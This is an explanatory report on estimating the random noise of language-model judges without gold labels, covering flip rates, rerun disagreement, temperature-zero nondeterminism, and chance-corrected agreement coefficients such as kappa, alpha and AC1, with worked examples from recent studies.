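# Measuring the noise of language-model judges without correct answers: flip rates, agreement coefficients, cycle counts and item-response models

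## What judge noise is and why it is measured without an answer key

A language-model judge is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that grades the answers of other language models. An evaluator sends it a fixed prompt and one or two answers to a question, and it returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described its two main forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and gives a pairwise verdict, either picking the better answer or declaring a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a pointwise score, often from 1 to 10. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing many systems pairwise takes many judgments. Pointwise grading takes fewer, but its scores can miss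 small differences between two answers and tend to shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

Several public leaderboards for chat models use such judges. MT-Bench has a judge grade answers to 80 two-turn questions. AlpacaEval 2 has one compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and Arena-Hard does the same with 500 prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) writes that practitioners treat leaderboard positions as stable and report a 1.2-point improvement as a finding. Judges are also used in training, and Yagubyan (2026) notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that they replace the reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In safety testing, a judge reads a written policy and the record of what an AI agent did, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) observe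 that benchmarks treat these verdicts as the truth about the agent and that deployment decisions are based on them.

Evaluators can check a judge against gold labels, meaning verdicts that people accept as correct, but often there are none. Human grading is slow and expensive, which is why evaluators turned to judges, and open-ended questions have no reference answer. Human graders also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences a little over 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed.

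Some questions have no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give the examples of helpfulness, where raters reasonably differ over how long an answer should be, and toxicity, which depends on cultural context. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible must still choose one, and the gold label doesn't show that the other was also defensible. When the researchers had five commercial models rate toxicity, the judge they selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings.

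### Random and systematic error

An evaluator without an answer key has plenty of verdicts but cannot check them. Writing down the judge's error as if a gold label existed helps show what the evaluator can still learn from the verdicts.

Take one pair of answers, A and B, and leave ties aside. Let *v* be 1 when a call to the judge picks A and 0 when it picks B. Let *p* be the probability that a call picks A, and let *g* be the gold label: 1 if A really is better, 0 if B is. The error of a single call then splits exactly in two:

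*v* − *g* = (*p* − *g*) + (*v* − *p*)

The first bracket is the systematic bias on this pair, which is the same on every call. The second is random noise, which changes from call to call, averages to zero and has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, derives the same expression for any single right-or-wrong grade. The noise is largest at *p* = ½ and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Pointwise scores split the same way, with the judge's average score in place of *p* and the answer's true quality in place of *g*.

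Squaring both sides and averaging gives the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(*v* ≠ *g*) = (*p* − *g*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the judge picks A on 80% of calls. If A is better, the error rate is 0.20, made up of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from noise. If B is better, the error rate is 0.80, made up of 0.64 from bias and 0.16 from noise. Repeated calls determine the noise term, but not whether the bias term is 0.04 or 0.64.

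### The split depends on what the evaluator repeats

"From call to call" is an incomplete description, because calls can differ in many ways. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably in replicate measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Both definitions depend on what counts as a replicate.

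The noise caused by position bias, a tendency to favour the answer shown first or the one shown last, depends on how the evaluator orders the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will pick A every time if the evaluator shows A first on every call, so *p* is 1 and the noise is zero. If the evaluator randomizes the order before each call, the same judge picks A half the time and the noise is as large as it can be.

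Most real judges fall somewhere in between. Write *p*₁ for the probability of picking A when A comes first, *p*₂ for the probability when A comes second, and *p̄* for their average. With random order the variance of a verdict is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = ½[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] + ¼(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first term is the average noise that remains when the order is fixed. The second is the position effect, which now counts as spread instead of bias. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.5, the terms are 0.17 and 0.04, for a total of 0.21.

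The same pattern occurs in clinical laboratories. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, show that the variance of a laboratory's control results over months equals the variance under constant conditions plus the variance of a bias that drifts from day to day. They object to calling the drifting bias random, because it is still a systematic error, even though it adds to the spread when results are collected over a longer period. The same objection applies to judges. Shuffling the order lets position bias cancel in an average over many verdicts, but each verdict still contains it, and an evaluator who recorded the order can separate it out.

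Published noise figures differ in whether they include position bias. Ayyagari's main experiment always puts the reference answer first, so a constant bias towards one position adds nothing to the variation between runs. Yagubyan randomises the order across 50 trials per question, so position bias adds to the variation. The two designs could therefore give different figures for the same judge and the same answers.

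Order is one of several facets, or conditions of measurement, and the wording of the prompt is another. Weng and colleagues rerun an identical prompt three times to get a baseline, then reword the safety policy without changing its meaning and count only the verdict changes in excess of that baseline. An evaluator who used only one wording would mistake its effect on the verdicts for a fixed property of the judge. The judge model can also be a facet. A harsh judge used alone has a constant bias, but if the evaluator draws judges at random from a panel, that judge's harshness adds scatter to the verdicts. A figure for judge noise is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which conditions stayed fixed and which varied.

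### What repetition cannot reveal

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses a picture to explain why noise can be measured without an answer key. Teams of shooters have fired at targets, and the reader sees only the backs of the targets, where the bull's-eye does not appear. The reader can still see which teams scatter their shots, though not whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to one side. In the same way, a researcher can study how much doctors disagree about a patient without knowing what the patient has.

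Repeated runs alone cannot show whether a judge is accurate. If one judge is right on every pair and another is wrong on every pair, neither changes a verdict over a hundred runs, so every statistic computed from the repeats is the same for both. Less extreme judges have the same problem, because replacing *p* with 1 − *p* on every pair leaves *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged. A judge that is right on 90% of calls varies exactly as much as one that is wrong on 90%. Telling them apart requires something from outside the repeats, such as a few gold labels or an assumption that judges are right more often than not.

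In measurement science, a measurement is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured one position. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, also warns that a consistently repeated bias can still be wrong. When the method was new, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under a change of order from 65% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt, but cautioned that the gain might not mean higher accuracy.

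Reliability puts a ceiling on validity, which is easy to compute for two-way verdicts. Let *m* be the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, the probability of the judge's less frequent verdict on a pair. If the pair has a gold label, the accuracy of a single call is either *m* or 1 − *m*. Over many pairs, average accuracy therefore lies between the average *m* and one minus the average *m*. If the average *m* is 10%, accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it is zero, meaning the judge is perfectly reliable, accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Accuracy is known without gold labels only if the judge picks at random between the two verdicts on every pair, in which case it is 50%.

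The ceiling applies to single calls. A judge that picks A on 70% of independent calls will favour A in about 98% of majority votes over 25 calls. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 2% if A is the better answer, but raises it from 70% to about 98% if B is better.

### Three meanings of "flip rate"

Researchers use "flip rate" for several quantities, including *m*, so this report uses one name for each. Yagubyan uses the term for the sample version of *m*, the share of repeated verdicts on a question that differ from the majority verdict. Ayyagari uses it for the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Other researchers count how often the preferred answer changes when the two answers swap places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) calls this the position-flip rate, while *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls it the "conflict rate" and uses "position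 consistency" for its opposite.

| Name | What it counts | Value for a two-way verdict | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the majority verdict on it | the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* | "flip rate" in Yagubyan |
| Rerun disagreement | Chance that two identical calls return different verdicts | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | "flip rate" in Ayyagari, "jitter" in Weng and colleagues |
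| Order flip rate | Share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes when the answers swap places | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) | "position flip rate" in Norman and colleagues |

Two calls to the judge disagree if the first picks A and the second picks B, or the reverse. Each case has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the probability of rerun disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict and never exceeds one half. This assumes that the calls are independent and share the same *p*. Cached responses are not independent, because the provider returns a saved verdict instead of running the judge again. Norman and colleagues therefore turned caching off, while Ayyagari did not and treats the measured rates as a lower bound.

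Confusing the flip rate with rerun disagreement can nearly double a figure. If ten runs split eight to two, the flip rate is 20%, but 16 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so the observed rerun disagreement is about 36%. (The formula gives 32% when *p* is exactly 0.8; the observed share is higher because it leaves out comparisons of a run with itself.) If ties are allowed, there are three possible verdicts, and rerun disagreement becomes one minus the sum of their squared probabilities. The flip rate can then reach two thirds, so a value above 50% does not mean that a judge is doing worse than chance.

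The order flip rate also includes noise that has nothing to do with order. A judge with no position bias has *p*₁ = *p*₂, and the formula in the table then reduces to 2*p*(1 − *p*), so some verdicts will change after a swap simply because the judge ran twice. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts flips more loosely, as changes from the judge's own verdict on a clean text after informal spelling or odd punctuation is added to it. This measures sensitivity to the input, which none of the three names covers.

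Researchers estimate judge noise from verdicts alone in five main ways. They rerun the judge, compute chance-corrected agreement, count cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), fit models that explain each score by the answer's hidden quality and the judge's tendencies, or divide the variance of scores among its sources. They disagree about whether any of these methods can separate random noise from systematic bias, whether cycles are noise at all, and how many comparisons a reliable estimate needs.

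## Rerunning the judge: flip rates and consistency scores

The simplest way to measure a judge's noise is to send it the same request many times and count how often the verdict changes. This requires no gold labels or statistical model, and it is cheap. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, obtained 23,652 AI reviews of conference papers for about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, ten reviews of each of a hundred papers would cost $58. But few researchers report doing it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once.

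### Fifty verdicts on one item

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B 50 times. It picks A 30 times, picks B 15 times and declares a tie 5 times. The majority verdict is A and 20 verdicts differ from it, so the flip rate is 40%. Yagubyan reports the complement, here 60%, as the judge's consistency with itself.

The flip rate ignores how the minority verdicts split. Outcome entropy takes the split into account. If *p*ₖ is the share of verdicts of type *k*, the entropy in bits is

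*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy is zero when all verdicts match, 1 bit for an even split between two verdicts, and about 1.58 bits for an even split among three. In the example, it is 1.30 bits. If the five ties had gone to B instead, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the entropy would fall to 0.97 bits. Rerun disagreement would also fall, from 55% to 49%, and is easier to interpret because it is a probability.

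Self-consistency can also mean unanimity, the share of items on which all runs agree. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times and counts how often all four of a judge's grades match. Unanimity becomes less likely with every added run. A judge that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time has an 81% chance of giving four matching verdicts but only a 60% chance of giving ten.

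The measured flip rate also depends on the number of runs. With few runs, the majority answer is whichever came up most in those runs, so the measured rate tends to be too low. A judge that chooses between two answers by tossing a fair coin has a true flip rate of 50%, but its measured flip rate averages 25% over three runs, 38% over ten and 44% over fifty. Rerun disagreement doesn't have this problem, and for this judge it averages 50% for any number of runs.

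### Yagubyan's 29 tasks

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks in ten categories, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and the judges' own scores for the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Pairs with an obvious winner would probably give lower flip rates.

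The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall, but very few tasks had rates near the mean. The medians were only 4% and 6%. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks (28%), and those eight accounted for about three quarters of its flips. In the task-by-task results, GPT-4o-mini had no flips on 11 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini had none on 14, although the summary table gives 8 and 10.

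The two judges are unstable on different tasks, although their average flip rates are nearly the same. Yagubyan concludes from the similar averages that the type of task matters much more than the choice of judge, but only two tasks have flip rates above 20% with both judges. On one mathematics problem, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 46% and GPT-4.1-mini's was zero, while on one ethics question GPT-4o-mini's was zero and GPT-4.1-mini's was 38%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the questions that are unstable with one judge will be the unstable ones with another.

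Yagubyan's figure of roughly one in seven is the chance that a call differs from the majority verdict. The paper describes it as the share of evaluations that would change on a rerun, but the chance that two calls differ from each other is at least 18%, calculated from the task-by-task flip rates. Yagubyan also counts 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes per hundred questions, but without gold labels the minority verdict may be the correct one.

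The highest flip rate, 56% for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning task, is described in the paper as worse than an even split. The most common verdict on that task was a tie, with 22 of the 50 votes, and the other 28 (56%) went to A or B. With three possible verdicts, random choice would give a flip rate of 67%, so 56% is very noisy but still better than chance.

A harder problem is that position bias may account for some of the flips, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. The paper is also unclear about its labels, since "A" means GPT-4o-mini's answer in the description of the data but the answer shown first in the results on position bias.

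The first meaning fits the results better. If "A" meant the first position, the judges would have had to choose by position alone in all 25 of the 58 judge-task combinations that had no flips. Under the first meaning, the flips include position effects, so the flip rate would be at most 13.6% with the order fixed. GPT-4o-mini's majority for A on 21 of the 29 tasks would then not be evidence of position bias, because the shuffling balances the positions. It could reflect a preference for answers from the judge's own model, which Yagubyan lists as a possible confound.

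### Flips at temperature zero

The obvious remedy is to make the judge deterministic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how concentrated that distribution is. At 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, a judge at temperature 0 always gives the same reply to the same request.

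Lower temperatures make judges more consistent. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which 30 answers were each scored five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

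Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always eliminate flips. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at that setting, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and software. If the answer order still varied in these runs, position bias could also explain them. A deterministic judge that favours the first answer would flip on half the trials, and the flip rate on one task did reach 50%.

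This explanation can't apply when the judge grades a single answer, because there is no order to vary. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested pass/fail grading in aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool never set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and on some borderline items up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict even when Tamba forced the model to take the most likely token at every step. Temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee a repeatable safety verdict, though seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how common such flips are in a whole benchmark.

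The usual explanation combines rounding with batching. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. These differences usually don't affect the output, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. All later text depends on that token, so a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict has many opportunities to diverge.

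Software can avoid the problem by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. The blog post *temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that users of hosted models generally can't choose such software. Some can't choose the temperature either. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting.

Some inconsistency barely changes with temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how much two Qwen3 models contradicted themselves when judging the same pair of answers. On the harder of two test sets, the smaller model's contradiction score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Contradictions that vary so little with temperature are unlikely to come mainly from random sampling.

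### When a flip rate of zero is misleading

A judge can appear perfectly consistent if its repeated responses come from a cache. Anand collected 350,000 judgments through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and planned to run each judgment three times. At first the gateway returned a saved copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats, so the estimated noise was zero. Anand discovered this from the logged response identifiers. Evaluators who rerun a judge should turn caching off where they can and check that every response has a new identifier.

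Greedy decoding can also produce a flip rate of zero on an item where the judge is almost evenly divided. Take a judge that replies with a single token, and let *p* be its probability of choosing A at temperature 1. At temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)]

If *p* is 0.6, the flip rate is 40% at temperature 1, 16% at temperature 0.25 and zero at temperature 0. The flip rate at temperature 0 would also be zero if *p* were 0.51 or 0.99.

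Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They argue that repeating a verdict under deterministic settings doesn't make it reliable, because it is still one sample from the model's distribution. Their argument holds when an evaluator fixes the random seed but leaves the temperature above zero, since another seed might have given another verdict. It is less convincing for greedy decoding with a one-token verdict, because the judge then returns its most probable verdict, as would a majority vote over very many calls at temperature 1.

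The argument is stronger when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Suppose the most likely line of reasoning has probability 0.4 and leads to A, while several less likely ones have a combined probability of 0.6 and lead to B. Greedy decoding could return A every time, although most sampled runs would return B.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a pipeline will repeat its results should measure flips at the settings the pipeline uses. To learn how close a decision was, the evaluator needs either repeated calls at temperature 1 or the probability of each rating. Some models provide these probabilities directly, including Jev, one of the reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested, so a single call shows how close the second most likely rating came.

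### Repeated numerical scores

The natural measure of noise in pointwise scores is the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same answer. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Each model scored every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Completeness scores varied the most, perhaps because judging completeness requires working out what a full answer would contain.

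The effect of temperature depended on the provider. Lowering it from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and reduced it for the two GPT models, but hardly changed it for the two Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0. Average scores were about the same at both temperatures. At temperature 1, Gemini gave a few answers 1 for accuracy on some runs and 0 on others, but scored most of the rest the same way each time. Some models also strayed from the required output format, which led to wrong or invalid scores, so part of the measured variation may come from the software that extracted the scores. The company's data are confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

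Newer models are also noisy. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The typical standard deviation of a model's ratings for the same paper was about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A larger study, by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, used nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to a news report, *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. The report's headline is backwards, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift. All ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

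Giving ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. If every paper were equally noisy, 56.5% unanimity would correspond to a flip rate of only about 5.5%, because 0.945 to the tenth power is roughly 0.565. If the noise is concentrated in some papers, as it was in Yagubyan's tasks, the average flip rate must be higher. The result is compatible with a judge that rarely departs from its usual score on most papers, and it can't be compared with Yagubyan's 13.6% without a conversion.

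### McDonald's omega

Flip rates and standard deviations measure how much a judge varies on one item. McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing, compares that variation with the differences between items. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty applied it to judges early on. They took 55 questions from three benchmarks, had five small open models answer each one, and asked a judge to pick the best answer 100 times, changing only the random seed. For *n* runs,

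ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ]

Here λᵢ is the strength of the link between run *i* and the judge's "true" judgment, θᵢᵢ is the error variance of that run, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of runs *i* and *j*, with the last sum over every pair of runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty assume that the runs' errors are independent, which makes the last term zero. They also assume that all runs measure the same thing. The "true" judgment is the judge's own and need not be correct. The order of the five answers stayed the same across the 100 runs, so any position bias counts as part of the "true" judgment.

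Their case for omega starts from a trial with three judges. They computed the agreement between the judges for each of the 100 runs and got values from 0.167 to 1.00. They conclude that agreement between judges is too sensitive to the seed to measure reliability. But half of the values lay between 0.395 and 0.469, so agreement typically varied much less between runs than the full range suggests.

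Omega has a drawback for anyone who calls a judge only once. If all runs are equally good, with the same λ and the same θ, the formula simplifies to

ω = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is the correlation between two single runs. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a closely related figure, the intraclass correlation, to be 0.417 for GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 11,513 papers over three runs, which is poor by the usual standards. Putting 0.417 into the formula with 100 runs gives an omega of 0.99. Omega describes the reliability of all the runs combined, so a value near 1 is compatible with very noisy single verdicts.

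A judge can look consistent across reruns simply by giving nearly every item the same verdict. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty recent models rate conference submissions from 1 to 4, and 473 of their 475 ratings were a 2 or a 3. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a 2 to 21 of 24 papers, and a rerun moved only one paper across the line between 2 and 3. But a judge that assigned 2s and 3s at random in the same proportions would have moved only about five. The raw count therefore has to be compared with the number expected by chance. Coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, which an evaluator can also compute over reruns, include that comparison.

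## Chance-corrected agreement: Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 when two sets of verdicts match on every item, 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often. In Guo's rerun of Claude Opus 5.5, one rating changed where chance alone would have changed about five, so the coefficient for those two runs would be roughly 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

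Evaluators correct for chance because the amount of agreement it produces varies from test to test. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives two reasons for this variation. First, chance agreement is higher when there are fewer labels. Two raters who choose at random among equally likely labels agree, on average, on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. Second, chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. If two raters each pass 95% of items and fail the rest, their expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% even if their verdicts are unrelated, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

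### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories that have no order. Let *p*ₒ be the raw agreement, the share of items on which the two match. If rater 1 uses label *c* on a share *a*ₒ of items and rater 2 on a share *b*ₒ, then unrelated raters would both use it on a share *a*ₒ*b*ₒ. Summing these products over all labels gives the expected agreement *p*ₑ, and

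κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most there could have been.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers as pass or fail and the evaluator runs it twice. Both runs pass 90 of the answers and both fail 2. Four pass only in the first run and four only in the second. Raw agreement is 0.92. Each run passes 94 answers and fails 6, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872, and kappa is 0.0328/0.1128, or about 0.29.

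Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which suits labels like "pass" and "fail" but not scores from 1 to 10, where 7 against 8 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 10. For ordered scores, weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more heavily, often in proportion to the square of the gap. Both versions need exactly two raters and a label from each on every item.

### Krippendorff's alpha

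Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which researchers code texts by hand. Its general form, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes it, is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is the average distance between two verdicts on the same item. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the average distance between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. If label *c* occurs *n*(*c*) times among *n* verdicts, and δ(*c*, *k*) is the distance between labels *c* and *k*, then

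*D*ₑ = Σ *n*(*c*) *n*(*k*) δ(*c*, *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

with the sum over all ordered pairs of labels. In the pass/fail example, *D*ₒ is 0.08. The pool holds 188 passes and 12 fails, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.113, and alpha is also about 0.29.

The formula does not refer to particular raters, so it works for any number of them. It also allows for missing data. If a call to the judge fails, that item contributes fewer pairs of verdicts, and an item with only one verdict contributes none.

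The evaluator chooses δ to fit the scale. For labels without an order, δ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores with equal intervals, it is the squared difference. For ordered labels, it depends on how many verdicts lie between the two labels being compared. If the verdicts are A, tie and B, and A and B occur equally often, a change from A to a tie counts a quarter as much as a change from A to B.

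With two labels and no missing ratings, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that estimates chance agreement from their pooled label rates. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that alpha equals κ + (1 − κ)/(*NR*), where κ is Fleiss' kappa, *N* is the number of items and *R* is the number of raters. In the example the difference is less than 0.004, so reporting one is enough.

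How the evaluator treats abstentions makes a larger difference. Many judges can answer "cannot assess", and Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle this: dropping those items, counting the answer as a fail, or keeping it as a third label. In their example of 100 paired verdicts, these treatments give kappas of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37 respectively. Dropping the items also limits the coefficient to those that were assessed, which are probably the easier ones.

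### The prevalence paradox

Now suppose the two runs agree on 46 passes and 46 fails and again split 4 and 4 on the rest. Raw agreement is still 0.92, but each run now passes half the answers, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84, almost triple its previous value. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and researchers call it the kappa paradox or the prevalence paradox.

Kappa is low in the skewed case because the two runs mostly failed different answers. Each run failed six, but only two answers failed in both, so a fail in one run was repeated in the other a third of the time. In the balanced case, 46 of 50 fails were repeated. An evaluator who uses the judge to find rare failures, as in safety testing, should worry about the kappa of 0.29. One who only wants to know how many verdicts would change on a rerun should use the raw disagreement rate, which is 8% in both cases.

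The paradox follows from what the coefficient measures. Let *p* be the probability that the judge passes a given answer, and *P* the average of *p* over all answers. Rerun disagreement on one answer is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that two verdicts from the whole pool differ is 2*P*(1 − *P*). With many answers, alpha over reruns is therefore

α = 1 − mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / [*P*(1 − *P*)] = variance of *p* / [*P*(1 − *P*)]

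Krippendorff's alpha is the share of the spread in verdicts that comes from differences between answers, so it depends on the test set as well as the judge. If every answer is about equally good, even a judge with few flips can have a low alpha.

For pairwise verdicts, alpha also depends on how the evaluator labels the answers. Suppose "A" always means the stronger system's answer and the judge picks A 94% of the time. If the evaluator instead assigns the letters at random for each pair, but keeps them the same in both runs, about half the verdicts become B. The runs still disagree on the same pairs, but alpha rises from 0.29 to about 0.84. A published alpha for pairwise verdicts is hard to interpret without knowing what the letters stood for.

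Skewed labels also make kappa unstable. If one of the eight split answers had instead failed in both runs, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42 in the skewed case but only from 0.84 to 0.86 in the balanced one. Kappa's standard error is also larger in the skewed case. If both runs pass every answer, the formula becomes 0/0. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), two models labelled research papers, and this problem arose on a subset where every paper had the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of safety judges, reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha because in some settings almost every verdict is "no".

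### Gwet's AC1

Other researchers replace kappa with Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient when labels are skewed. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 for models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it for GPT-4o's judgments of search results. In groups of documents that nearly all had the same label, kappa fell towards zero but AC1 did not.

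AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different *p*ₑ. For two labels, *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives it as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the pooled share of passes. This is how often two unrelated raters would disagree if each passed a share *q* of the items. In the skewed example, *p*ₑ is 0.1128 instead of kappa's 0.8872, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128)/(1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

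| Two runs over 100 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 shared passes, 2 shared fails, 8 splits | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 shared passes, 46 shared fails, 8 splits | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Each run passes 94% of answers at random (expected values) | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The last row shows the main argument against AC1. A judge that ignores the answers and passes 94% of them at random would get an AC1 of 0.87, higher than the judge in the balanced example, whose runs agree on 46 fails. Menzner and Leidner point out more generally that AC1 can be positive even when raters draw their labels independently. They also cite a 2023 reply by Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not give a better estimate of the same quantity.

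That reply seems right. Kappa compares the runs with judges that have the same pass rates but ignore the answers. AC1 uses a baseline that shrinks as labels become more skewed, so it stays close to raw agreement. AC2 is a version of AC1 for weighted disagreements. The appendix to *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on legal search, calls AC2 "more reliable" under skewed labels. It is more stable, but a judge can get a high value by nearly always giving the same label. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the coefficient before seeing the results and publishing the raw agreement and label shares with it.

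### Reruns of one judge

Kappa and alpha measure repeatability when computed across reruns of the same judge. Alpha suits this better because the runs are interchangeable and there are often more than two.

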